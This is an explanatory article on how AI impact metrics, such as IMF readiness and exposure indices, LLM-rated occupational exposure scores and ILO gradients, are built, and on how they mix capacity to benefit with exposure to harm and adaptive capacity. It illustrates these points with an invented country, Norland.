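# Separating capacity to benefit from exposure to harm in AI impact metrics

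## The three quantities that AI impact metrics try to capture

Governments, international bodies and researchers use AI impact metrics to estimate how artificial intelligence will affect jobs, incomes and public services. The two most common kinds are occupational exposure scores and readiness indices. Occupational exposure scores measure how much of each job's work AI could do or greatly speed up, and researchers add them up over a workforce to get a country's AI exposure. Readiness indices, which some publishers call preparedness indices, measure how well placed a country is to adopt or govern AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes both kinds and cites them in its economic policy advice to governments.

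Singapore is at or near the top on both preparedness for AI and exposure to it. It ranks first among the 174 countries on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, with a score of 0.80 out of 1, according to *Singapore*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. The scores describe 2023, and they were still the ones in the IMF's database when *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of countries' control over their own AI, drew on it in October 2026. *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* (Khan, 2024), a background paper for the IMF's regular review of the country, puts about 77% of employed residents in highly exposed occupations. The average for advanced economies is 60%, with a range of roughly 46% to 78%, according to *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the IMF study that introduced the index.

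Readers cannot tell from the two rankings whether this is good news for Singapore, and some have guessed wrong. *S'pore Is Going To Lose Work Opportunities Due To AI Taking Over*, from the small Malaysian news site WeirdKaya, presents the Preparedness Index as a finding that Singapore runs the highest risk in Asia of losing jobs to AI. A high score on that index means that a country is well placed to adopt AI. The mistake is easy to make, because the rankings have been presented alongside warnings about jobs. When the IMF launched its online dashboard for the index, Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, described the rankings and warned in the same post that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, while about 30% could benefit.

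Khan estimates that 38.9% of employed residents in Singapore hold jobs that AI could make more productive, and 38.6% hold jobs where it is more likely to replace them. Managers, teachers and health professionals are in the first group, and clerical workers are in the second. The second group includes 49% of employed women but only 29% of employed men, partly because 15% of the women do clerical support work, compared with 4% of the men.

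### Gain, harm and recovery

The Singapore figures relate to three separate quantities, which are easier to see in an invented country, Norland. Norland has ten million workers, three million of them clerks in banks, insurance companies and government offices. Broadband is fast and cheap everywhere. Unemployment insurance pays a third of a worker's previous wage and stops after three months.

Norland's broadband is part of its *capacity to benefit*, meaning the conditions that let a society turn AI into output, income or better services. Economists also call this absorptive capacity. It includes reliable electricity, digital skills and firms able to reorganise their work around a new tool. Capacity to benefit is different from the number of jobs that AI could help, though the two are easy to confuse. A country can have many such jobs and still lack the conditions to benefit. The World Bank's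 *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts the share of jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive at 16.2% in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in high-income countries. But many developing countries lack the power supply, internet access and skills to use AI well, and nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity.

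The three million clerks are most of Norland's *exposure to harm*, meaning the jobs, incomes or services that AI could damage, counted before anyone responds. Even a good retraining scheme doesn't reduce this exposure, because it starts after the damage. Exposure to harm also includes more than jobs. Georgieva (2026), writing as head of the IMF, warned in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could also reduce labour income and erode the tax base, and the World Bank is concerned about governments that let biased AI into their decisions.

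*Adaptive capacity* is the ability of people who are harmed to adjust and recover. A 55-year-old clerk laid off by a bank in Norland gets three months of benefits at a third of her pay, so she will probably take the first job she can get, which may be much worse than her old one. In a country with a year of decent benefits and a retraining course, the same layoff would harm her less. The field's more careful users of the term *vulnerability* define it as high exposure to harm combined with low adaptive capacity, and Norland has both.

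The quantities need separate names because one can change while another stays the same. If Norland's parliament tripled unemployment benefits, adaptive capacity would rise, but the number of clerks whose work AI could take over would not change. If the country had very few clerks and kept its current low benefits, exposure to harm would be low, but adaptive capacity would be just as poor as it is now. The remedies also differ, and they come from different budgets, often under different ministers. Georgieva recommends digital infrastructure and a skilled workforce to speed adoption, and unemployment insurance and retraining for workers whom AI displaces.

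Researchers outside economics make similar distinctions. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) covers the misuse of AI for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. It scores a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity separately, using Australia as its worked example. Its "vulnerability" is closer to exposure and weakness before an attack, and includes factors such as how much a society relies on digital services. Coping capacity includes emergency response plans, while adaptive capacity includes AI literacy and citizens' preparedness.

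The three quantities are distinct, as height and weight are, but they share some causes. Digital skills help a Norland clerk use AI at work, and they also help her find another job if she loses this one. Fast broadband makes it easier for the bank to install both software that assists clerks and software that replaces them. The quantities may also rise and fall together across countries, since rich countries tend to have more of everything. This makes them hard to measure separately.

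### Why the same software can be a gain or a loss

Much of the confusion starts with what a technology does to a single job. Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether people or machines will do each one. New technology changes who or what does which task. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter on this approach, uses the smartphone as an example. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, assembling the parts, tracking stock and selling the phone. Craft workers, unskilled workers with machines, or robots could do the assembly.

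Suppose a Norland insurance company employs 100 claims clerks. They spend 40% of their hours typing paper forms into a database and the rest on the phone with customers. The company buys AI software that reads the forms.

The software displaces labour from a task. Because clerks no longer do the typing, the company could handle the same claims with 60 of them. This is the *displacement effect*, and if it were the only effect, AI would be bad for clerks.

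But claims are now cheaper to process, so the company can cut its prices and sell more policies. More policies mean more phone calls, which people still have to answer. If business grows by a quarter, the company needs 75 clerks. This is the *productivity effect*, in which cheaper production raises output, and higher output raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do.

Someone then has to check how the software processed the messier forms and deal with customers who dispute the result. This work did not exist before. If it takes 15 clerks, the total rises to 90. Economists call this the *new-task effect* or, following *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), the reinstatement effect, because it puts labour back into production.

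Ten jobs have gone. But if cheaper policies had increased business by three quarters, the company would need 105 clerks for the phones and 15 for the checking, or 120 in all, which is 20 more than it started with. The software is the same in both cases, and so is the clerks' AI exposure, at 40% of their hours. The outcome depends on how many more policies people buy when the price falls, which a list of the clerks' tasks doesn't show.

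The invented numbers leave out wages and everyone who does not work for the insurer. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a change in a group's pay has four parts: the gain from higher productivity, the tasks the group itself loses or acquires, shifts in demand between industries, and what they call ripple effects. For example, when clerks who lose their jobs apply to be receptionists, receptionists' pay falls too, although no reception work has been automated.

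Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more tasks of new kinds, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Because these are comparisons between groups, they miss any gain that automation brought to everybody at once, and the period ends years before chatbots. Even so, they are decent evidence that the direction of the effect depends on what a technology does to tasks, so knowing only that it affects a group's tasks is not enough to show whether the group will gain or lose.

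Acemoglu and colleagues argue against sorting technologies into those that replace workers and those that "augment" them, meaning that they make workers more productive, and counting the second group as gains. Augmentation can also put people out of work. Suppose the insurer next buys a tool that lets each clerk handle twice as many calls. If customers call no more often than before, the company needs half as many people on the phones, and many clerks lose their jobs. New tasks are a more reliable sign of gains in their model, because they always raise wages for the workers who get them.

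Cazzaniga and colleagues ran a similar comparison for a whole economy, using a model fitted to the United Kingdom. In every scenario, AI takes over the same amount of work, enough to cut labour's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points. When AI strongly supports workers in jobs such as law and medicine but adds little to overall productivity, the total income of low earners falls by 2% and that of top earners rises by almost 8%. If AI also raises productivity strongly, everyone's income rises, from 2% at the bottom to almost 14% at the top. The size of the cut in labour's share is based on British experience between 1980 and 2014, so the results are not forecasts, but they show that displacement alone is a poor guide to how incomes will change.

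A gain in jobs does not always benefit the people who had the old ones. In the example where the insurer employs 120 clerks, the 15 who check the software may be new graduates, while the typists with twenty years' experience are looking for work. Cazzaniga and colleagues make the same distinction between jobs and workers. Because of this distinction, adaptive capacity would matter even in a country that gained on average.

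### Two kinds of mixing

AI impact metrics blur these quantities in two ways. One is that people read a single number as both a gain and a loss.

The IMF's estimate that about 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI has repeatedly appeared alongside both warnings and optimistic forecasts. *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (Human Resources Director, 2026) cited it on October 12, next to a warning from Singapore's president that AI was already reducing demand for graduates in their first jobs. Three days later, Georgieva cited it in an essay that raised the possibility of an extra half a percentage point of global growth a year and said there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market". The figure fits both pieces because it doesn't measure gain or loss.

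In economic models, greater exposure often means larger gains. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the growth that AI could bring by multiplying the fraction of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI affected a fifth of an economy's tasks and cut their cost by a tenth, output would grow by about 2%. *The global impact of AI* (Cerutti, Pascual and colleagues) likewise scales each region's productivity gains by its exposure, along with its preparedness and its access to chips and data. In its more optimistic scenario, output rises over ten years by 5.4% in the United States but 2.7% in low-income countries, partly because fewer jobs in those countries are exposed. A model of this kind would count the exposure of Norland's three million clerks as a potential gain, while newspapers present it as a threat.

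The World Bank reports the share of jobs that AI puts at risk of automation separately from the share that it could boost. The share at risk is 14.2% in high-income countries and 4.5% in developing ones, while the share that AI could boost is nearly the same in both. If no job is counted twice, the two shares add up to 32.9% in high-income countries and 20.7% in developing ones. A reader who saw only these totals would know that rich countries are more exposed, but not that about four fifths of the difference comes from jobs at risk.

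The other kind of mixing comes from adding up unlike things. A *composite indicator* is one score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Rescaling comes first, to put figures with different units, such as internet subscriptions and years of schooling, on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1. The makers then decide how much each indicator should count and combine them, often by taking an average. The IMF's index is a composite indicator. It is the average of four scores, as Voronoi's *Which Countries Are Most Prepared For AI?* explains, and each score is based on several indicators.

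The problem is that the index averages measures of different quantities. Digital infrastructure reflects capacity to benefit. The IMF's score for human capital and labour market policies covers both digital skills, which mostly reflect capacity to benefit, and social safety nets, which reflect adaptive capacity. Cazzaniga and colleagues defend the index's breadth on the ground that a country needs all the parts at once, since good networks are of little use without people who can work with them. That is a good reason to look at all the parts but a weaker reason to average them, because good broadband does not replace the income of workers who lose their jobs. Norland, with its excellent networks and three months of benefits, could get the same score as a country with generous benefits and hardly any internet, although Norland needs better unemployment insurance and the other country needs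 better networks.

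## How occupational exposure scores are built

In the Norland example, AI could take over 40% of the claims clerks' hours. For real jobs, researchers have to estimate such figures by going through what people do at work and judging how much of it AI could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) did this for the United States, and most later work either reuses its ratings or disputes them. Its best-known finding is that about 80% of American workers hold jobs in which large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. For 19% of workers, the share is at least half.

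### From a list of tasks to one number

Occupational exposure scores use data from O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For example, it lists setting up and monitoring equipment such as ventilators as a task of acute care nurses, and confirming sales by e-mail as a task of online merchants.

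A rater takes a task and imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI model of the day. Would the model cut the time for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality? Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The rater then picks a class:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model doesn't halve the time. Repairing faulty products on an inspection line is E0 because it takes hands, and so is anything that needs a lot of face-to-face contact.
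- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone halves the time, as it does for translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length.
- **E2, exposure through extra software.** The chatbot alone isn't enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on top of it that would be. Prescribing antihistamines is E2. The model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, but a doctor has to make the decision.
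- **E3, exposure through images.** The time falls if the model can also read and create images. Eloundou and colleagues fold this class into E2 in all their analyses.

In "GPTs are GPTs," Eloundou et al. describe their threshold, a 50% cut in task time, as somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. Under this threshold, a job would score zero even if AI cut the time for every one of its tasks by 40%.

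To turn the classes into a number, each E1 task counts as 1 and each E0 task as 0. E2 tasks get a weight somewhere between, which later authors write as δ. If all tasks matter equally, the score is:

score = (share of tasks in E1) + δ × (share of tasks in E2)

Suppose a clerk in a Norland bank has ten equally weighted tasks. Three are E1, such as drafting letters, four are E2 because the model would need a connection to the bank's records, and three are E0, such as counting cash. The clerk's exposure score depends on δ, the weight given to E2 tasks. The score is 0.30 when δ is 0, 0.50 when δ is 0.5, and 0.70 when δ is 1.

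Eloundou and colleagues calculate all three versions and call them α, β and ζ. They mostly use β, the middle one, because somebody still has to invest in building the extra software. The choice matters even more for the country as a whole than for the clerk. The share of American workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% under α, 19% under β and up to 49% under ζ.

Tasks differ in importance, so Eloundou and colleagues give double weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as core to the occupation. If the bank clerk's three E0 tasks were core and the other seven were not, her β score would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. This correction is crude because a core task may take five minutes a day. They admit that ignoring the importance of tasks gives odd results, such as a reasonably high score for barbers.

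"GPTs are GPTs" uses two sets of ratings, one from people and one from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the models well but mostly had not done the jobs they were rating. The average exposure scores (β) are close, at 0.30 from people and 0.34 from GPT-4, but the two sets agreed on only about two thirds of individual tasks. Later researchers have mostly used the GPT-4 ratings.

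### Other ways to score a job

Felten, Raj and Seamans start from abilities instead of tasks. They identify the human abilities AI has been getting better at, such as understanding written text, and score each occupation by how much it relies on them. Webb compares the wording of AI patents with the wording of O\*NET tasks, so an occupation scores high when AI patents describe things its workers do.

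A newer approach measures what people already use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, matched Claude traffic to O\*NET tasks. They count a task as covered if it appears in at least 100 observations of work use and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a β of at least one half. Covered tasks get full weight when people hand the whole task to Claude and half weight when they work through it with Claude. The resulting scores are much lower than the theoretical ones. In computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33% of tasks, while the β ratings imply 94%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and 30% of American workers have none.

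This evidence has two weaknesses, although it looks the most solid. First, it still relies on the 2023 ratings. If GPT-4 rated a task E0, the task scores zero however often people use Claude for it. Second, it depends on who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared usage on different platforms with the US government's projections of job growth to 2034. With Claude conversations from December 2024, more exposed occupations had slightly better projected growth, though the link was not statistically significant. With conversations from February 2026, the link was negative and statistically significant. The projections were the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from the usage data.

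The families also give different results. After accounting for other measures, Eloundou and colleagues found almost no link between their scores and the ability-based ones. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes a wider comparison by Frank and colleagues (2025). Scores published over a decade were only weakly correlated, some of them negatively. None predicted unemployment risk well by itself, but a combination of several did much better. Most claims about "AI exposure" rest on a single score, which is a reason to be suspicious of them.

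### Ratings from 2023 in a world of newer models

GPT-4's ratings are more than three years old but still in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a paper on working conditions, uses them as its primary measure, alongside the ability-based scores from 2021. Cohere (2026) notes that the IMF, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and proposals in the US Senate have referred to the 2023 findings.

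The rubric describes a model that can handle about 2,000 words of context and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. Current systems can search the web, use office software and carry out long, multi-step tasks. Some of the "additional software" that raters had to imagine in 2023 is now a standard chatbot feature.

Updating the scores by running the rubric again with a newer model gives results that depend on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the same rubric to the same tasks with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and compared the results with the original GPT-4 ratings. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3%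 to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. Both models date from 2025, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

The choice of rating model can change the estimated effect of AI on jobs. When Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effects county by county, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. They call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. A higher score from a newer model could mean that AI has improved or only that the newer model rates more generously, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

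### What changes the number of exposed workers

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that exposure scores go out of date quickly and need regular checking. In November 2026 they published an index that others can rerun, in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent version of O\*NET. They kept the four classes and the half-the-time threshold but updated the imagined AI system to one that can plan, browse the web and work in standard office programs.

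They then varied the context and the calibration. In some runs, each model received news and research passages about the task and facts about working conditions in the occupation. It also had to split the task into steps and base its label on the step that takes up most of the time. In some versions of the index, they weighted the seven models so that the combined score matched Claude usage as closely as possible.

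With δ at one half and no calibration, context cut the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Calibration cut it further, to 30.1 million. The 2023 GPT-4 ratings give 36.2 million. But changing δ had the largest effect, as the table shows.

| Weight on tasks that need extra software (δ) | GPT-4 ratings of 2023 | Seven models with context | Seven models with context and calibration |
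|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

*American workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5, from Mouchel and colleagues.*

With the GPT-4 ratings, the count of exposed workers is 5.5 million if only direct exposure counts and 74.1 million if software that doesn't exist yet counts in full, even though every task stays in the same class. The new index finds more exposed workers than the old ratings do under the first rule and far fewer under the second, because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that need extra software or images, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven newer models also put more tasks in E1,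 the direct exposure class, than GPT-4 did.

Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the right value of δ, because δ expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. They tested which value best matches actual Claude usage, and the best match was one half for the 2023 ratings and 0.25 for the calibrated index. Even if the two had agreed, the match would only reflect the tasks people already take to Claude, not what firms could do with software they haven't built.

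Data can show which tools exist and how fast firms are adopting them, but how much an exposure score should count unbuilt tools depends on what the score is for. A ministry planning ten years of retraining has good reason to count software that firms will probably build, while an office preparing for next month's unemployment claims has very little reason to.

The individual scores are less reliable than the lesson about δ. Court reporters fall from 0.96 under the GPT-4 ratings to 0.21 under the calibrated index, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. No outside panel of workers has checked these labels. The seven models are fairly small, so they may be too cautious in judging what larger, more capable systems can do. Calibration also adds bias, because Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers and fitting the index to their behaviour causes the largest proportional drop in scores for the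 lowest-paid jobs.

### From jobs to countries

A country's exposure score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by the number of people employed in each, which comes from employment statistics. If a country had three million clerks with a score of 0.60 and seven million other workers with an average score of 0.20, its score would be 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.32.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, July 2026) covers 141 countries. It uses scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, instead of the American ratings. For the ILO scores, 1,640 workers judged a sample of tasks from a Polish list of occupations. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on them predicted scores for the remaining tasks.

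Luxembourg has the highest average exposure score, at 0.37, with Singapore just behind. The United States scores 0.32, India 0.22 and Burundi, the lowest, 0.14. Singapore's 0.37 is consistent with Khan's figure of 77% of its residents in highly exposed occupations, because Khan counted the people above a cut-off, while Murugan and colleagues averaged everybody's scores.

They then replaced the ILO scores with the 2023 ratings, and then with a third index, and the ranking of countries hardly changed. The rank correlations with their original ranking were 0.993 and 0.990, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings are this similar, despite the disagreements over accountants, because they mostly reflect how many people work in offices. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91% of the variation in national scores. Any index that scores desk work above farming will rank Luxembourg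 above Burundi, however it scores accountants.

The ranking of countries is robust, but it contains less information than 141 separate scores might suggest. All three indices rate tasks or jobs against recent AI, so the test also leaves out older families, such as the patent-based scores, where the disagreements are larger. The ranking can also stay the same while the level of exposure doubles, so a country's rank gives its government little help in estimating how many workers to prepare for.

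Murugan and colleagues also compared their scores with AI use and found that more exposed countries use Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools much more. But the exposure score explained almost nothing beyond what average income and the white-collar share already explained. Another limit is that an occupation gets the same score in every country, although a secretary in Burundi may do quite different work from one in Luxembourg.

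### A number without a sign

Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between AI that makes workers more productive and AI that displaces them. Many users of the scores nevertheless assume that exposure is either good or bad for workers.

Economists who estimate growth make it positive. Acemoglu's growth estimate, which first circulated in 2024, takes four steps:

1. About 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI.
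2. Automating them is worth the money in only 23% of cases. 20% × 23% gives 4.6% of tasks affected.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of an affected task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. 4.6% × 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years.

The arithmetic is correct. When Acemoglu accounts for some tasks being harder for AI to learn than the ones researchers have tested, his estimate of the gain drops to 0.53%. The weakest input is probably the 23%, which comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) of image-recognition software, a rather different product from a chatbot.

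Most later estimates are higher. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses the same formula and the same 23%, and gets a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The gain is larger partly because Arnon expects cost savings to grow over time, and partly because Arnon interprets the same labels differently. For this calculation, Acemoglu and Arnon both use a second scale from Eloundou and colleagues, which sorts tasks by how much of the work AI could complete. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do half the task, and left the category out. Arnon used the original definition and counted the category at 70%. Mostly because of this, Arnon's exposed share of the economy is 40%, twice Acemoglu's.

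*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much larger number, extrapolated from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers. It keeps the 19.9% exposed share, raises the gain per task to 175% and multiplies by labour's 57% share of costs, which comes to about 20% over the decade. This estimate is unreliable because it leaves out the 23% step, and so assumes that firms will automate every exposed task. It also uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving, and no cost can fall by 175%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs about 64% less time. Using 64% lowers the result to about 7%, and restoring the 23% step lowers it to 1.7%, close to Arnon's figure.

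Filippucci and Schief (2024) expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, or very roughly 2.5% to 6% in total. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists their range beside Acemoglu's and uses half of Acemoglu's lower estimate for the cautious scenario in its climate model. Published estimates of the gains range from about half a percent to 20%.

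Other researchers treat the same kind of score as a measure of the risk of harm. Anthropic presents its usage score, which includes the β ratings, as a measure of displacement risk. Arnon uses exposure both ways on one page, basing the growth forecast on the 40% and charting how job growth has stalled since 2021 in the occupations that AI could automate most. Murugan and colleagues define exposure as neither positive nor negative and use it to predict AI adoption, but they treat it as a threat when they turn to remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan's own score is low, at 0.22, but they raise it to 0.30 because so many of its families live on wages earned in Russia and AI could cost migrants their income.

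If high exposure meant harm, the harm should be visible in the job market by now. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers between late 2022 and early 2026. They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely significant. They also found that the government's projected job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of extra coverage by Claude. The β ratings alone, which score a task that AI takes over the same as one it speeds up, had no relationship with projected growth.

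## Dividing exposure into automation and augmentation

To say who might lose from AI, researchers have to split the exposure score into *automation exposure*, where they expect AI to replace the worker's labour, and *augmentation exposure*, where they expect it to make the worker more productive. IMF researchers base the split on the setting of a job, such as how much harm a mistake would do. The ILO looks at how evenly exposure is spread across a job's tasks, and Anthropic looks at how people use its chatbot. The IMF and ILO methods both rank clerks as most at risk, but they give different results for many professionals, who make up a large part of the workforce in rich countries.

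### The IMF's complementarity score

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) starts from the ability-based exposure scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans, which rate lawyers and telemarketers as about equally exposed. But software can do telemarketing tasks such as describing a product and recording a customer's details by itself, while society is unlikely to leave a lawyer's task of persuading a jury to a machine. The paper gives each occupation a score, θ (theta), for *complementarity*, the potential for AI to support a worker instead of replacing her.

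Pizzinelli and colleagues build θ from the O\*NET database, which rates occupations on 57 "work contexts", the physical and social conditions of the work. They chose the 11 they judged most relevant and added the "job zone", a grade from 1 to 5 for the education, training and experience an occupation requires. The table shows how they grouped these into six components, with invented scores for a bank clerk and a lawyer in Norland.

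| Component | O\*NET items | Clerk | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | 50 | 75 |
| Responsibility | For outcomes, for other people's health | 40 | 50 |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors, closeness to other people | 30 | 25 |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | 50 | 75 |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed), unstructured work | 40 | 75 |
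| Skills | Job zone × 20 | 40 | 100 |

Each work context has a value from 0 to 100. Pizzinelli and colleagues reverse the one for automation, so that jobs that machines already do in part get low scores. They average the items within each component, average the six components, and divide by 100. This gives θ = 0.42 for the clerk and 0.67 for the lawyer. They then reduce each occupation's exposure score:

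adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

θ_min is 0.31, the lowest score of any occupation, which belongs to hand cutters and trimmers. If the clerk and the lawyer both start with an exposure of 1, the clerk ends up with 0.89 and the lawyer with 0.64. The highest θ is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, so the formula never removes more than 47% of a job's exposure.

With the adjustment, clerical workers have the highest scores of any broad group, and managers and professionals drop well below them. Pizzinelli and colleagues applied it to labour surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. The United States and the United Kingdom were much more exposed than the other four on the original scores, but the adjustment narrowed the gap because many of their exposed workers are professionals. Highly exposed jobs with low complementarity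 were spread evenly between low and high earners, while those with high complementarity were held mostly by high earners, so the gains could be more unequal than the losses.

Cazzaniga and colleagues used the method to produce the IMF's best-known figures. They estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, which could benefit roughly half of those jobs and harm the other half. Total exposure is 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Khan used the same approach and found that Singapore's exposed workers split almost equally between the two groups.

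These shares depend heavily on the IMF's cutoffs. An occupation counts as exposed if it scores above the median occupation, so half of all occupations are exposed whatever AI can do. In rich countries, 60% of workers are exposed because more of them work in the upper half. If every exposure score doubled, the figure would still be 60%. Pizzinelli and colleagues also divide high from low complementarity at the median. They warned that their scores only compare occupations with one another, and that it would not be prudent to say how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. Three months later, the IMF published such a number in a note that all five co-wrote.

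### Does education belong in the score?

The main objection to θ is that part of it measures capacity to benefit from AI rather than what AI does to a job. Pizzinelli and colleagues include the job zone because occupations with long training can more easily add AI skills to their courses. That is an ability to learn to use AI. In the invented example, the job zone alone accounts for 40% of the gap between the clerk and the lawyer. A country with many graduate jobs therefore looks less threatened partly because those jobs require degrees. If a ministry compares this result with a readiness index that includes skills, it counts education twice.

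Responsibility makes a judge hard to replace, because the law and the public want a person to answer for the verdict. This is a good reason to expect less harm, but it doesn't show that AI will make the judge more productive. The formula only discounts the risk of replacement. The IMF moves from "hard to replace" to "likely to benefit" later, when it describes the high-complementarity half of exposed jobs as the ones that could gain.

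The defence is that θ describes what an occupation demands, regardless of who holds the job. A lawyer gets the same θ in Colombia as in the United States, and the score does not rise when a country improves its schools. Pizzinelli and colleagues also say that workers who can't use AI may lose pay or employment even in a high-complementarity occupation, and that they leave out national infrastructure. They recalculated θ six times, leaving out one component each time, and found that no single component drives the results.

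This is a reasonable defence of θ as a description of occupations, but it doesn't justify the education component. If leaving it out changes little, the IMF could drop it and have a cleaner measure. More seriously, these checks compare θ only with its own parts and with other exposure scores, so they don't show that workers with a high θ have done better since AI arrived. Pizzinelli and colleagues add that θ could become less useful as AI improves and people trust it with more responsibility. The exposure scores they start from also leave out software that acts autonomously, though current AI agents already carry out long tasks with little supervision.

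### The ILO's four gradients

Pizzinelli and colleagues consider task lists too narrow a basis for the split, but Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) use only task lists in *Generative AI and Jobs*. Their index, which the ILO built with the Polish research institute NASK, scores every task from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate it. For each occupation, they calculate the mean task score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean.

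Suppose a payroll clerk has five tasks with scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70. The mean is 0.66 and the standard deviation is only 0.04. AI could do much of every task, so little would be left for the clerk. A shop assistant has scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.26. AI could take over much of the stock records and the product descriptions, and the assistant would still serve customers and fill shelves. Gmyrek and colleagues sort occupations with these rules:

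| Category | Mean | Condition on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | 0.6 or more | μ − σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | below 0.4 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | below 0.5 | μ + σ is above 0.4, but below 0.5 |
| Not exposed | all other occupations | |

The payroll clerk is in gradient 4 and the shop assistant in gradient 1. A worker whose five tasks all score 0.38 has the same mean as the shop assistant but counts as not exposed, because no single task is easy to automate.

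Gradient 4 roughly corresponds to automation, and gradient 1 to augmentation. The ILO's first index, from 2023, used those two labels, with a category called "the big unknown" between them. That category covered 16.2% of the world's employment, more than the 13% in the augmentation group, so the new version replaced it with a scale.

One weakness of the scale is that the condition on the spread has no effect in gradient 3, because any occupation with a mean of at least 0.5 meets it automatically. A job with a mean of 0.55 gets the same label whether its tasks have similar or very different scores, even though the spread was measured to distinguish these cases. Another weakness is that Gmyrek and colleagues give every task equal weight, because the international list of occupations doesn't show how much time each task takes.

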